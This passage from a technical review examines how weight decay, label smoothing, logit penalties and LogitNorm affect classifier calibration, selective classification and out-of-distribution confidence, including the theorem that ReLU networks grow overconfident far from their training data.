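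In a network that normalises after every layer except the last, multiplying all the weight matrices by c therefore multiplies the logits by c instead of c^l. In the four-layer example with c = 0.7, confidence would be 0.93 instead of 0.62. Normalisation layers also have adjustable scales, which can enlarge the features again unless weight decay applies to them too.

Weight decay still affects the normalised layers through the effective learning rate, which is how far an update turns the weights. When a unit's weights are half as long, the same change to them is proportionally twice as large, so the gradient doubles. The update is then twice as long and is applied to weights half as long, so it turns them about four times as far.

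The size of these turns depends on the strength of the penalty, λ. The gradient of a normalised unit is at right angles to its weights, because changing their length alone has no effect on the loss. Each gradient step therefore lengthens the weights slightly, while weight decay shortens them. For plain gradient descent with step size η, the two effects balance when each update turns the weights by roughly √(2ηλ) radians. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, that is about 0.6 degrees per update. A λ a hundred times larger gives about 6 degrees, which could easily prevent training from settling. This may partly explain why Galloway and colleagues' heavily penalised WideResNet trained so poorly.

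If normalisation cancels the scale of the earlier layers, the last layer should matter most for confidence. *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer* (2025) reports that weight decay affects confidence essentially through the final layer in graph networks, which classify items connected by links. These networks tend to be underconfident, so the remedy was to reduce the penalty on that layer, which moved the network's representations of the classes further apart. Changing the penalty throughout the network often reduced accuracy a lot. Graph networks differ from image classifiers in other ways, so this result is consistent with the argument about normalisation but does not test it. Penalties on the logits avoid the problem of cancelled scales.

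### Weight decay and calibration on familiar data

Lowering a classifier's confidence is an improvement only if it was too high, and Guo and colleagues found that it often was. On CIFAR-100, the average confidence of a five-layer LeNet closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. In a smaller convolutional network, adding batch normalisation slightly improved accuracy but worsened calibration.

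They also retrained the 110-layer ResNet with different amounts of weight decay. Accuracy was best at an intermediate setting, but calibration kept improving well beyond it. The calibration error rose slightly only at the strongest settings, which they thought might reflect trouble with training. Another of their experiments shows why accuracy and calibration can diverge. Late in the training of a similar ResNet, the test error fell from 29% to 27%, but the test loss rose because the network's probabilities were getting worse.

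Guo and colleagues did not claim that low weight decay caused the overconfidence, and the trend they found has not held for every later design. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the newest image classifiers of the time were among the best calibrated, notably those without convolutions. Model size and the amount of pretraining did not fully explain the difference, so the researchers concluded that architecture was a major factor.

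More recent measurements confirm the benefit of ordinary amounts of weight decay. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, trained four kinds of network on different types of data. For each, they chose the λ that gave the lowest loss on held-out data and also trained networks without weight decay. The table gives averages for single networks.

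| Network and data | Chosen λ | Test error with / without decay | Calibration error with / without decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.00075 | 4.9% / 8.1% | 0.012 / 0.058 |
| Graph network, chemical compounds | 0.0032 | 20.1% / 19.0% | 0.042 / 0.143 |
| Fully connected network, forest survey data | 0.000056 | 3.4% / 3.3% | 0.003 / 0.007 |
| Recurrent network, news articles | 0.000056 | 10.0% / 12.1% | 0.045 / 0.103 |

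Weight decay at least halved the calibration error in every case, even in the graph network and the fully connected network, where accuracy was slightly better without it. All the networks except the recurrent one use batch normalisation, so weight decay can improve calibration even where the c^l rule fails. However, the chosen weight decay values are close to the usual range or below it, so we can infer little from them about penalties a hundred times as strong.

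Trained networks can still be extremely confident. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026), a paper on protecting classifiers from being copied, measured the median confidence of three image networks. It was above 0.99999 for a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, 0.994 for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, and 0.9996 for a 50-layer ResNet on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. These medians show how large the logits have become, but they don't prove overconfidence, since the networks may be right about those images.

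Scaling all logits by the same factor would hardly affect the most confident predictions until it had made the less confident ones very uncertain. On CIFAR-10, the gap between the two highest logits was 14.4 for the median image and 3.9 for an image at the tenth percentile. Counting only those two classes, the logits would have to shrink to about 15% of their size to lower the median image's confidence to 0.90, which would also lower the other image's confidence from 0.98 to 0.64.

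Other work connects calibration to sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around the current weights. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) tracked both while training a small fully connected network on CIFAR-10. With plain gradient descent, sharpness and calibration error rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.83 on the training images and 0.96 on the test images. But the correlation on test images was only 0.15 with the optimiser AdamW and −0.10 with Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the size of updates in different directions.

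Morosini and colleagues explain the link through the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, widening the margins lowers both the calibration error on those images and an upper bound on the sharpness. Test images that the network misclassifies have negative margins, and training does not correct them, so the network can become more confident in its wrong answers. With the Muon optimiser, the calibration error fell almost to zero on the training images but stayed high on the test images.

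Weight decay also affects sharpness. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (2026), weight decay damped the swings in sharpness as convolutional networks trained, and it could lower the threshold around which sharpness settles in fully connected networks. Weight decay might therefore improve calibration partly by keeping training in less sharply curved regions. But Morosini and colleagues did not vary weight decay, and their results with AdamW and Muon suggest that any such benefit would depend on the optimiser.

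### When the penalty is too strong

In the linear classifier, even a huge penalty left the weights pointing in a useful direction. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) proves that, unlike in a single-layer model, the best solution for a deeper network has all its weights at zero once the L2 penalty reaches a certain strength.

A toy network with one weight per layer shows why. Suppose all l weights equal b, the input is 1 and the correct output is also 1. With squared error, the total to minimise is

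(b^l − 1)² + (λ/2) × l × b².

With one layer, the best output is 2/(2 + λ), which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero. With two layers, it is 1 − λ/2, which falls steadily to zero at λ = 2 and stays there. With three layers, it declines to 0.5 as λ rises to about 0.79, then jumps to zero. It jumps because the output depends on b³, which for small b is far smaller than the b² in the penalty. Increasing the weights slightly from zero therefore adds more to the penalty than it takes off the error, even when much larger weights would give a much lower total loss.

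Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, proved the same pattern for networks of any width without activation functions. Linear regression has no threshold, networks with one hidden layer collapse gradually, and deeper ones collapse abruptly. They also observed the pattern in experiments on networks with activation functions. Because zero is always a local minimum in the deeper networks, training that starts from small weights can get stuck there even when the penalty is below the threshold. To prevent this, they proposed raising the norm in the penalty to a higher power, so that the penalty shrinks faster than the signal near zero.

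Networks with several outputs can collapse in stages. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, showed that a deep linear network loses the relationships it has learned between inputs and outputs one at a time as the penalty grows, from the weakest in the data to the strongest.

Classifiers seem to behave similarly. Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST while increasing the L2 penalty step by step. They found five changes in behaviour. At the fifth, the weights fell almost to zero and the network stopped being useful. They did not work out what the network lost at each of the first four. If the linear theory applies, the network would have lost the subtler distinctions between digits before the obvious ones.

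A ten-class network whose weights are all zero gives every input, familiar or not, the same probabilities. If its biases are zero too, each class gets 0.1, the lowest confidence possible. On a test set with equally common classes, this network is right 10% of the time, which is no better than chance but matches its confidence, so its expected calibration error is zero. Low confidence or low calibration error under strong weight decay is therefore informative only alongside the network's accuracy.

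## Regularisers that act on the outputs instead of the weights

Weight decay lowers confidence indirectly, by shrinking the weights that produce the logits, and batch normalisation can cancel much of the effect. Other regularisers change how the loss depends on the logits or probabilities. Their penalty depends only on the network's outputs for the training examples, so it is the same for two networks with the same outputs, however large their weights are.

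### Four ways to restrain the outputs

Label smoothing changes the target probabilities, which are ordinarily 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. With K classes and a smoothing strength α, the target becomes 1 − α + α/K for the correct class and α/K for each of the others. For ten classes and α = 0.1, these are 0.91 and 0.01. The loss is lowest when the correct logit is ln 91, or about 4.5, above the others, and a larger gap raises the loss.

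The confidence penalty lowers the loss for uncertain predictions without changing the labels. In *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) subtract β times the entropy of the output from the loss. The entropy, H(p) = −Σ p ln p, is zero when one class has all the probability and ln K when all K classes have equal probability.

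Label smoothing and the confidence penalty both penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the network's output and equal probabilities for all classes. The divergence depends on which distribution comes first, and the two methods use opposite orders, so label smoothing penalises extreme confidence much more strongly. For example, if a ten-class network's confidence rises from 0.999 to 0.999999, with the remaining probability shared equally among the other classes, label smoothing's divergence rises from 5.9 to 12.1, while the confidence penalty's rises only from 2.29 to 2.30.

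A logit-norm penalty adds λ‖z‖ to the loss, where z is the vector of logits and ‖z‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Some versions use ‖z‖² or a different norm. Unlike label smoothing and the confidence penalty, it also penalises adding the same number to every logit, which doesn't change the probabilities.

Logit normalisation, or LogitNorm, fixes the length of the logit vector instead of penalising it. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, divide the logit vector z by τ‖z‖ before the softmax during training. They used τ = 0.04 for CIFAR-10, which gives every example's vector a length of 25. Training can then lower the loss only by changing the vector's direction. At test time, they compute confidence from the original logits, whose length can differ between inputs.

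The table shows which gap between the correct logit and the others minimises the loss for a single example with ten classes. Here, p is the probability of the correct class.

| Method | Loss for one example | Best gap | Confidence at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −ln p | No limit | Approaches 1 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | (1 − α)(−ln p) + α × average of −ln p over all classes | 4.5 | 0.91 |
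| Confidence penalty, β = 0.1 | −ln p − βH(p) | 10.0 | 0.9996 |
| Logit-norm penalty, λ = 0.1 | −ln p + λ‖z‖ | 4.5 | 0.91 |
| LogitNorm, τ = 0.04 | −ln p, from logits divided by τ‖z‖ | 26.4 after division | Almost exactly 1 in training |

Weight decay limits the weights, and through them the logits of every possible input, without setting such a target for any example, whereas the output methods apply their penalty only to the training examples.

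### Clustering scores instead of growing the margin

Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, worked out what a finite target does to a linear classifier. In the two-class case, let z be the score multiplied by the label, so that it is positive when the classifier is right. Their loss for one example is

ℓ(z) = (1 − α) ln(1 + e^(−z)) + α f(z),

where f is a convex (bowl-shaped) penalty with the same value at z and −z. Label smoothing is one case, and f(z) = z² is another.

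At α = 0, if some boundary separates the classes, the weights again grow without limit and their direction approaches the one with the widest margin (the distance from the boundary to the nearest training examples). When α is above zero, the loss is lowest at a finite score, z*. With f(z) = z² and α = 0.1, z* is about 1.11, a probability of 0.75. An example with a score of 3 is correctly classified, but its loss would now fall if the weights gave it a lower score.

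A linear classifier usually can't give every example a score of exactly z*, so training gathers the scores as closely around it as it can. For normally distributed data, this determines the direction of the weights:

1. The average score m and the standard deviation s both grow in proportion to the length of the weight vector, so the ratio s/m depends only on its direction.
2. For a given average score, a wider spread raises the average of a convex loss.
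3. The best direction therefore has the smallest s/m, and the length of the weight vector then brings the scores close to z*.

The direction with the smallest ratio is w ∝ Σ⁻¹(j − i), where i and j are the class averages. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the inputs vary within a class and how they vary together. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, from 1936. The proof covers every convex f and every α above zero, so a stronger penalty changes the length of the weight vector but not its direction. For other data distributions, the result is exact if the loss is quadratic. It should hold approximately when the scores are close to z*, because the loss is nearly quadratic there.

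This argument doesn't apply to L2 regularisation, because the L2 penalty depends on the norm of the weights. All the examples share those weights, so the total loss doesn't split into one term per example, each with its own best score.

### Fisher's direction and the line between the averages

Very strong weight decay turns the weights towards the line joining the class averages, whatever the variances. Suppose the averages are (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and both classes have a standard deviation of 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. The line between the averages has direction (1, 1). Fisher's method divides each component by that coordinate's variance, giving (1/4, 4), or equivalently (1, 16). The result gives most of the weight to the vertical coordinate, where the classes overlap less.

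| | Strong weight decay | Logit penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the weights | (1, 1) | (1, 16) |
| Tilting angle | 0° | 41° |
| Error on new data | 16.6% | 2.0% |
| Distance from each class average to the boundary | 1.41 | 1.06 |

With the logit penalty, the classifier makes far fewer errors here and loses only a quarter of the distance, but the loss can be much larger. If the averages are (−1, −0.1) and (1, 0.1), with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, Fisher's direction makes practically no errors, compared with 15.6% for the line between the averages. But its tilting angle is 84 degrees, and each class average lies only 0.1 from the boundary instead of 1.0. A logit penalty can therefore lower confidence while leaving a classifier just as easy to fool with small changes to the input, because it does not discourage large weights on low-variance inputs.

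Rescaling the inputs changes the effect of an L2 penalty but not that of a logit penalty, because the weights can be adjusted to keep the logits the same. Beck and colleagues tested a related prediction by training a linear classifier to separate aeroplanes from cats, using features from a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network. Stretching the features in directions unrelated to the class averages substantially reduced the accuracy of the unregularised classifier, but reduced the accuracy of the regularised one less. The regularised classifier's accuracy had also jumped with a small α and then levelled off, as the theory predicts. The features were fixed in this test, and they leave open what happens when a deep network learns its features under the same penalty.

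Setting a linear classifier's weights to the difference between the average three and the average seven also lowers its accuracy on real digits. Galloway and colleagues tested such a classifier, whose weights were roughly those that training with a strong L2 penalty had produced. It misclassified about 5.2% of test digits, compared with 1.6% for an earlier logistic regression.

### Why lower confidence can be less informative

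In selective classification, a classifier answers an input only when its confidence passes a threshold and leaves the other inputs to a person or another system. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its risk is the error rate among those answers. The trade-off between coverage and risk depends only on how the confidences rank the inputs, so a regulariser that lowers every confidence can do harm if it lowers confidence more on correct predictions than on incorrect ones.

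In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found that label smoothing makes a network's confidence a worse guide to which of its answers are wrong. They trained networks on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and varied only the smoothing strength, α. Label smoothing slightly lowered the error rate over all test images. But when the networks could skip images and had to keep errors to 1% of those they answered, the smoothed networks could answer almost none. In a street scene, networks with and without smoothing both mistook part of the pavement for road, but the smoothed network was much more confident in the mistake.

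The harm increased on a mix of 40,000 ImageNet photographs and 50,889 sketches of the same classes. A ResNet-50 classified only the 10% of images on which it was most confident, about 9,088.

| α | Sketches among the answers | Errors | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,148 | 168 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 1,666 | 470 | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 2,280 | 774 | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 2,362 | 905 | 10.0% |

A vision transformer, a network without convolutions, showed the same trend. Its errors rose from 125 at α = 0 to 548 at α = 0.3.

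If a network learned the smoothed targets perfectly, this problem would not arise. A true probability p would become (1 − α)p + α/K, which preserves the ranking. Xia and colleagues trace the harm to examples the network has learned less well. Compared with ordinary training, smoothing adds

α(1 − P_error − 1/K)

to the slope of the loss with respect to the highest logit, where P_error is the probability that the prediction is wrong. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the extra slope is 0.09 for a prediction that is certain to be right and −0.01 for one that is certain to be wrong. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so smoothing pushes down the top logits of correct predictions and slightly raises those of wrong ones. Test images showed the expected pattern: at equal confidence, the smoothed network's wrong predictions tended to have higher top logits than its correct ones. The ordinary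 network showed little difference.

This pattern also suggests a repair that needs no retraining. Xia and colleagues subtract the average logit from every logit, then divide the highest result by a norm of all the results. To compute the norm, they raise each absolute value to a power, add these up and take the matching root, choosing the power on held-out data. Suppose a correct prediction has logits of 4 and 2 for its top two classes and −0.75 for each of the other eight, while a wrong one has 6, 4 and −1.25. Softmax gives the wrong prediction more confidence, 0.88 against 0.83. With a power of 5, the repaired scores are 0.975 for the wrong prediction and 0.994 for the correct one, so the correct prediction now ranks higher. In the experiments, the repair brought smoothed networks close to ordinary ones in selective classification without losing their gain in accuracy. It made little difference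 to ordinary networks.

Other output regularisers cause similar harm. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, tested three network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used AUROC to measure how well confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones, rather than familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.90 with ordinary training, 0.89 with LogitNorm, 0.88 with a logit-norm penalty and 0.81 with label smoothing. All three methods scored below ordinary training for all six combinations of network and dataset, although label smoothing and the logit-norm penalty improved calibration. Calibration compares average confidence with average accuracy, so a method can improve it by lowering every confidence, even if it erases the difference in confidence between easy and hard images.

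Zhu and colleagues also explain why a method that detects unfamiliar inputs well can be worse at detecting mistakes. Mistakes on familiar data tend to occur where classes overlap, so the best rule rejects inputs for which no class is very probable. Unfamiliar inputs can also lie far to one side of all the classes, and detecting them requires comparing how likely the input is under the familiar and unfamiliar sources. To address mistakes, they trained towards flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss.

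### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Wei and colleagues directly compared ordinary training, a logit-norm penalty and LogitNorm. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and measured the average length of its logits on familiar test images and on unfamiliar images of house numbers from SVHN. From these lengths one can calculate the highest confidence that ten logits could produce. The AUROC figures are averages over six unfamiliar datasets.

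| Training | Logit length, familiar / SVHN | Highest possible confidence at that length | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.80 / 10.91 | above 0.999 / above 0.999 | 0.916 |
| Logit-norm penalty | 1.90 / 1.74 | 0.45 / 0.41 | 0.733 |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 / 0.49 | 0.35 / 0.16 | 0.969 |

The logit-norm penalty made the network much less confident on house numbers, but it lowered confidence on familiar images almost as much, and the network separated the two less well than with no penalty. LogitNorm gave unfamiliar images much smaller logit norms than familiar ones. On CIFAR-100, it raised AUROC from 0.751 to 0.857.

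The regularised network's confidence needs correction before it can be used as a probability. On CIFAR-10, the expected calibration error rose from 0.032 to 0.670 because the network's accuracy was much higher than its confidence. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.004, slightly below the 0.007 of the ordinary network after the same correction.

Later work confirms the benefit for far OOD data but not for near OOD data. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on four training sets, including ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet, and again used the softmax confidence as the score.

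| Training data | Near OOD AUROC, ordinary / LogitNorm | Far OOD AUROC, ordinary / LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 / 0.923 | 0.907 / 0.967 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 / 0.785 | 0.778 / 0.815 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.833 / 0.827 | 0.901 / 0.930 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.760 / 0.746 | 0.852 / 0.915 |

Wei and colleagues reported almost no loss of accuracy, but Ding and colleagues found losses of 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points on the three smaller training sets. They attribute the weaknesses to the features that feed the last layer. LogitNorm concentrates most of the variation in these features along a few directions, which discards information that could distinguish similar images. Unfamiliar images already tend to have short feature vectors under ordinary training, and LogitNorm strengthens this tendency.

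Their alternative divides the logits by the average distance from the features to the boundaries between the predicted class and each other class. On the full ImageNet, this raised AUROC to 0.769 for near and 0.932 for far OOD data. It still scored slightly below ordinary training for near OOD data on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200.

Label smoothing has a worse record. Lee and Cheon (2020), in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, trained WideResNets on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Smoothing worsened OOD detection at every strength they tried, and stronger smoothing worsened it more. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, AUROC dropped sharply once the smoothing strength α exceeded the value that gave the best calibration. They point out that the uniform part of the smoothed target is the same target that other methods use for outliers during training, so smoothing partly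 trains the network to treat familiar images as unfamiliar.

Not all soft targets cause this harm. Lee and Cheon also trained networks only on familiar images, using as targets the output probabilities of a "teacher" network that had been trained with outliers. These networks detected unfamiliar images about as well as the teacher. This suggests the harm comes from giving every wrong class the same probability, which removes information about how an image resembles other classes.

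Pereyra and colleagues tested the confidence penalty on six benchmarks covering image classification, language modelling, translation and speech recognition. The penalty improved strong models on them, but none of the benchmarks tests the detection of unfamiliar inputs. The formula does not imply better detection either, because the penalty lowers confidence only on training examples.

The evidence on mixup, which trains on weighted blends of two images and their labels, is contradictory. *On Mixup Training* (2019) reports that mixup greatly lowers confidence on unseen classes and random noise, and separates noise from familiar inputs almost perfectly. But *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) shows that mixup includes an implicit form of label smoothing, and *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) reports that mixup lowered the AUROC of softmax confidence by 3.6%.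 How training uses the blends may explain part of the disagreement. In *RegMixup* (2022), adding mixup as an extra term in the loss gave an AUROC more than 9% higher than plain mixup when SVHN was the unfamiliar data.

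## Why weight decay cannot make a network unsure far from its data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that almost no ReLU network stays unsure far from its data, whatever penalty shaped its weights. This includes networks trained with weight decay, even though weight decay limits the logits of every possible input and so might seem better than a penalty on the outputs at keeping a network unsure about unfamiliar inputs.

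### Confidence along a ray

Multiplying every number in an input x by a positive factor α gives a new input αx. As α grows, αx moves along a ray that starts at the origin and passes through x. Hein and colleagues proved that, for almost every x, the probability of one class tends to 1 as α grows. The exceptions are so rare that a randomly chosen x has no chance of being one. The proof has three steps:

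1. Wherever the same ReLU units stay above zero, each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. There are finitely many combinations of units, so the input space divides into finitely many such linear regions. Each region is convex, which means that a straight line between two of its points never leaves it.
2. A ray that leaves a convex region cannot re-enter it. Since the number of regions is finite, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.
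3. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are fixed. The class with the largest slope v_k·x ends up with the highest logit, and its lead over every other class grows without limit, so its probability tends to 1.

Suppose the logits for three classes have slopes of 0.3, 0.1 and 0 along a ray and constants of −2, 1 and 0. At α = 10 the logits are 1, 2 and 0, and the network predicts the second class with a confidence of 0.67. At α = 50 they are 13, 6 and 0, and it predicts the first class with a confidence of 0.999.

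The theorem's only condition is that no two classes have the same v_k in a region. Hein and colleagues could hardly imagine a normally trained network violating this condition unless its output was constant, and they knew of no way to make training produce a violation.

The proof covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with the usual kinds of pooling. Batch normalisation doesn't prevent the effect, because after training it uses fixed averages, which makes it a linear step. But *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that people often overstate the theorem's scope, which is limited to ReLU-type networks.

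Layer normalisation, for example, is not a linear step, because it recomputes the average and standard deviation of a layer's values for each input. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single such layer keeps a network's expected output bounded at any distance from the data. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained to convergence on squared error. In the paper's tests on small networks, the output of an ordinary ReLU network continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the output of networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off. But a bounded output can still give high confidence. With ten classes, a logit of 10 for one class and 0 for the rest gives a confidence of 0.9996.

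### What a penalty changes

Suppose a logistic classifier has one input x and one weight w, and the real members of class +1 lie around x = 1. Its probability for that class is 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), which reaches 95% when wx = ln 19, or about 2.94. Shrinking the weight from 5 to 0.5, as weight decay might, moves that point from x = 0.59 to x = 5.9.

| x | Confidence, w = 5 | Confidence, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
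| 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 1 (typical member) | 0.993 | 0.62 |
| 5.9 | above 0.999 | 0.95 |
| 20 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

With the smaller weight, the classifier becomes overconfident only at ten times the distance, but its confidence still rises with distance. At either weight, an input at x = 20, far beyond any example, gets a higher confidence than a typical member of the class.

In a deep ReLU network without biases, moving the input farther out can exactly offset the effect of smaller weights. Multiplying the input by α multiplies the logits by α, so if smaller weights cut the logits to 24% of their size, as in the earlier four-layer example, moving the input 4.2 times as far out along the same ray restores them. Training with a weight penalty also changes the direction of the weights, which can change the winning class on a ray and how steeply its lead grows, but the theorem still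 applies to the new weights.

The exception is when a very strong penalty drives all the weights to zero. Every class then has the same slope, which violates the theorem's condition, but the resulting classifier is useless.

Temperature scaling, like moderate weight decay, only changes how far from the training data an input must be before confidence becomes extreme. Refusing to answer when confidence is low doesn't help either, because the network's confidence is high on these distant inputs.

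### How much room images leave

Pixel values have a fixed range, usually written as 0 to 1, so α can't grow without limit and the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. In the one-dimensional example, if x could not exceed 1, a weight of 0.5 would keep the confidence of every possible input at or below 0.62. A strong penalty could therefore keep the confidence for every image below a chosen threshold, but that would include images that do belong to the class.

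Hein and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks become overconfident within this range. For images of uniform random noise, they found the smallest α at which the network was 99.9% confident. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. They then reduced every value above 1 to 1 to make the results valid images. At a factor of 8.1, this sets nearly 90% of the values to the maximum, so the images are mostly white. Depending on the training set, the networks were still more than 95% confident on 98.7% to 99.9% of the resulting images.

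Other kinds of input, such as time, have no natural upper limit. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) considers networks that take a brain scan and a time as inputs and predict the patient's disease at that time. Their predictions already reached their limiting behaviour a few years beyond the observed data.

### Networks whose confidence returns to uniform

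A radial basis function (RBF) network has the opposite behaviour. It computes each logit from the distances between the input and the N training examples x_1 to x_N:

f_k(x) = Σ a_kn × exp(−γ‖x − x_n‖²).

Each term is largest at its own example and fades to zero with distance, at a rate set by γ. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so every class has nearly the same probability.

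Hein and colleagues calculated how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training example. For any two classes, add up the absolute differences between their coefficients a_kn, and let A be the largest such sum. Two logits can then differ by at most A × exp(−γr²). With K classes, it follows that every probability is within ε of 1/K whenever

r² ≥ (1/γ) × ln(A / ln(1 + Kε)).

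With ten classes, γ = 1, ε = 0.01 and A = 100, confidence is at most 0.11 beyond a distance of 2.6. Raising A to 1,000 increases that distance to 3.0, or by only about 15%, whereas a tenfold change in the logistic classifier's weight changed its 95% distance tenfold. The shape of the functions in an RBF network limits the confident region, and the size of the weights has little effect.

RBF networks are much less accurate than deep networks on photographs, so most researchers have tried to give ReLU networks some of this behaviour instead.

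### Training for low confidence around noise

One approach adds inputs that belong to no class and trains the network to give them low confidence. Hein and colleagues made these inputs from uniform noise and from training images with their pixels shuffled. They blurred both so that neighbouring pixels had similar values, as they do in photographs, and then restored the contrast. These inputs made up half of each training batch, and the loss included the logarithm of the network's confidence on them.

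A second version of the method resembles adversarial training. For each noise image, it searches for the change of at most 0.3 per pixel value that raises confidence most, then penalises the confidence on the altered image.

All the networks, including the ordinary one used for comparison, were trained with a weight decay of 0.0005. Hein and colleagues included it to make the comparison demanding, since weight decay was known to reduce overconfidence. This is a typical strength, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a much stronger penalty. The table gives the mean confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10.

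| Test inputs | Ordinary training | Low confidence on noise | Low confidence around noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise optimised for confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Adversarial examples | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |
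| *Test error* | *8.87%* | *8.87%* | *8.44%* |

Training on noise alone taught the network to recognise noise, but a search starting from the same noise still found nearby images that the network classified with almost full confidence. Only the version that included the search in training prevented this. That version also lowered confidence on adversarial examples, which were not used in training. Neither version made any real difference on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10.

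The theorem still holds after this training, because the networks are still ReLU networks. For CIFAR-10, the median factor by which noise had to be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3. After the scaled noise was brought back into the valid range, only 3.4% of the images had a confidence above 95% for CIFAR-10, but 50.2% still did for SVHN.

Later experiments did not reproduce the result without reducing accuracy. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019), training around outliers raised the test error from 5.6% to 6.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.3% to 25.2% on CIFAR-100, although the search for outliers started from photographs instead of noise. In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured increases from 5.8% to 6.9% and from 23.0% to 26.0% on the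 same two datasets, and confidence on house numbers fell only from 0.84 to 0.82. Later results support the effect on optimised noise, but the benefit for natural images seems to depend on details of the training.

### Photographs as outliers

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) proposed using a large collection of real images or texts as the unfamiliar examples. The hope is that a network trained to be unsure about many kinds of outliers will also be unsure about new kinds.

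Meinke and Hein tested this method with 80 million small photographs as the source of outliers. For a CIFAR-10 network, it raised the AUROC for telling CIFAR-100 images apart from familiar ones from 0.873 to 0.953, so it helped where noise had failed. But it failed against optimised noise. For each of five training sets, they searched the neighbourhoods of 200 noise images and every time found an image on which the network was more confident than on the median familiar test image.

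The choice of outliers also matters. According to *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022), which studied the related task of anomaly detection, the method is unreliable when the normal data are very diverse or the anomalies very subtle. Random photographs were not very informative outliers for detecting defects in manufactured products.

### Uncertainty about the last layer

Ordinary training produces a single value for each weight. A Bayesian network instead has a probability distribution over its weights, and averages the predictions from different values.

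In the one-dimensional example, suppose the weight is normally distributed with mean 5 and standard deviation 5. At a large positive x, nearly every positive weight gives a probability close to 1, and nearly every negative weight gives one close to 0. As x grows, the average probability therefore approaches the probability that the weight is positive, which is 0.84. With a standard deviation of 2, the limit is 0.994.

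Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that such a limit below 1 exists for two-class ReLU networks, even if only the last layer has uncertain weights. They use a trained network's weights as the averages. The spread of each weight depends on how sharply the loss curves around it, so a weight is very uncertain if changing it slightly would hardly affect the fit to the data.

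The L2 penalty acts as a prior in this calculation, an assumption about the weights before seeing any data. Adding (λ/2)‖w‖² to a loss summed over the examples is equivalent to assuming that each weight comes from a normal distribution around zero with variance 1/λ. For a single weight, the variance after training is then about 1/(λ + h), where h is the curvature of the loss without the penalty, so a larger λ makes the weight less uncertain. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that, for a network whose weights are already fixed, increasing λ raises confidence back towards its original level, both near the data and far from it.

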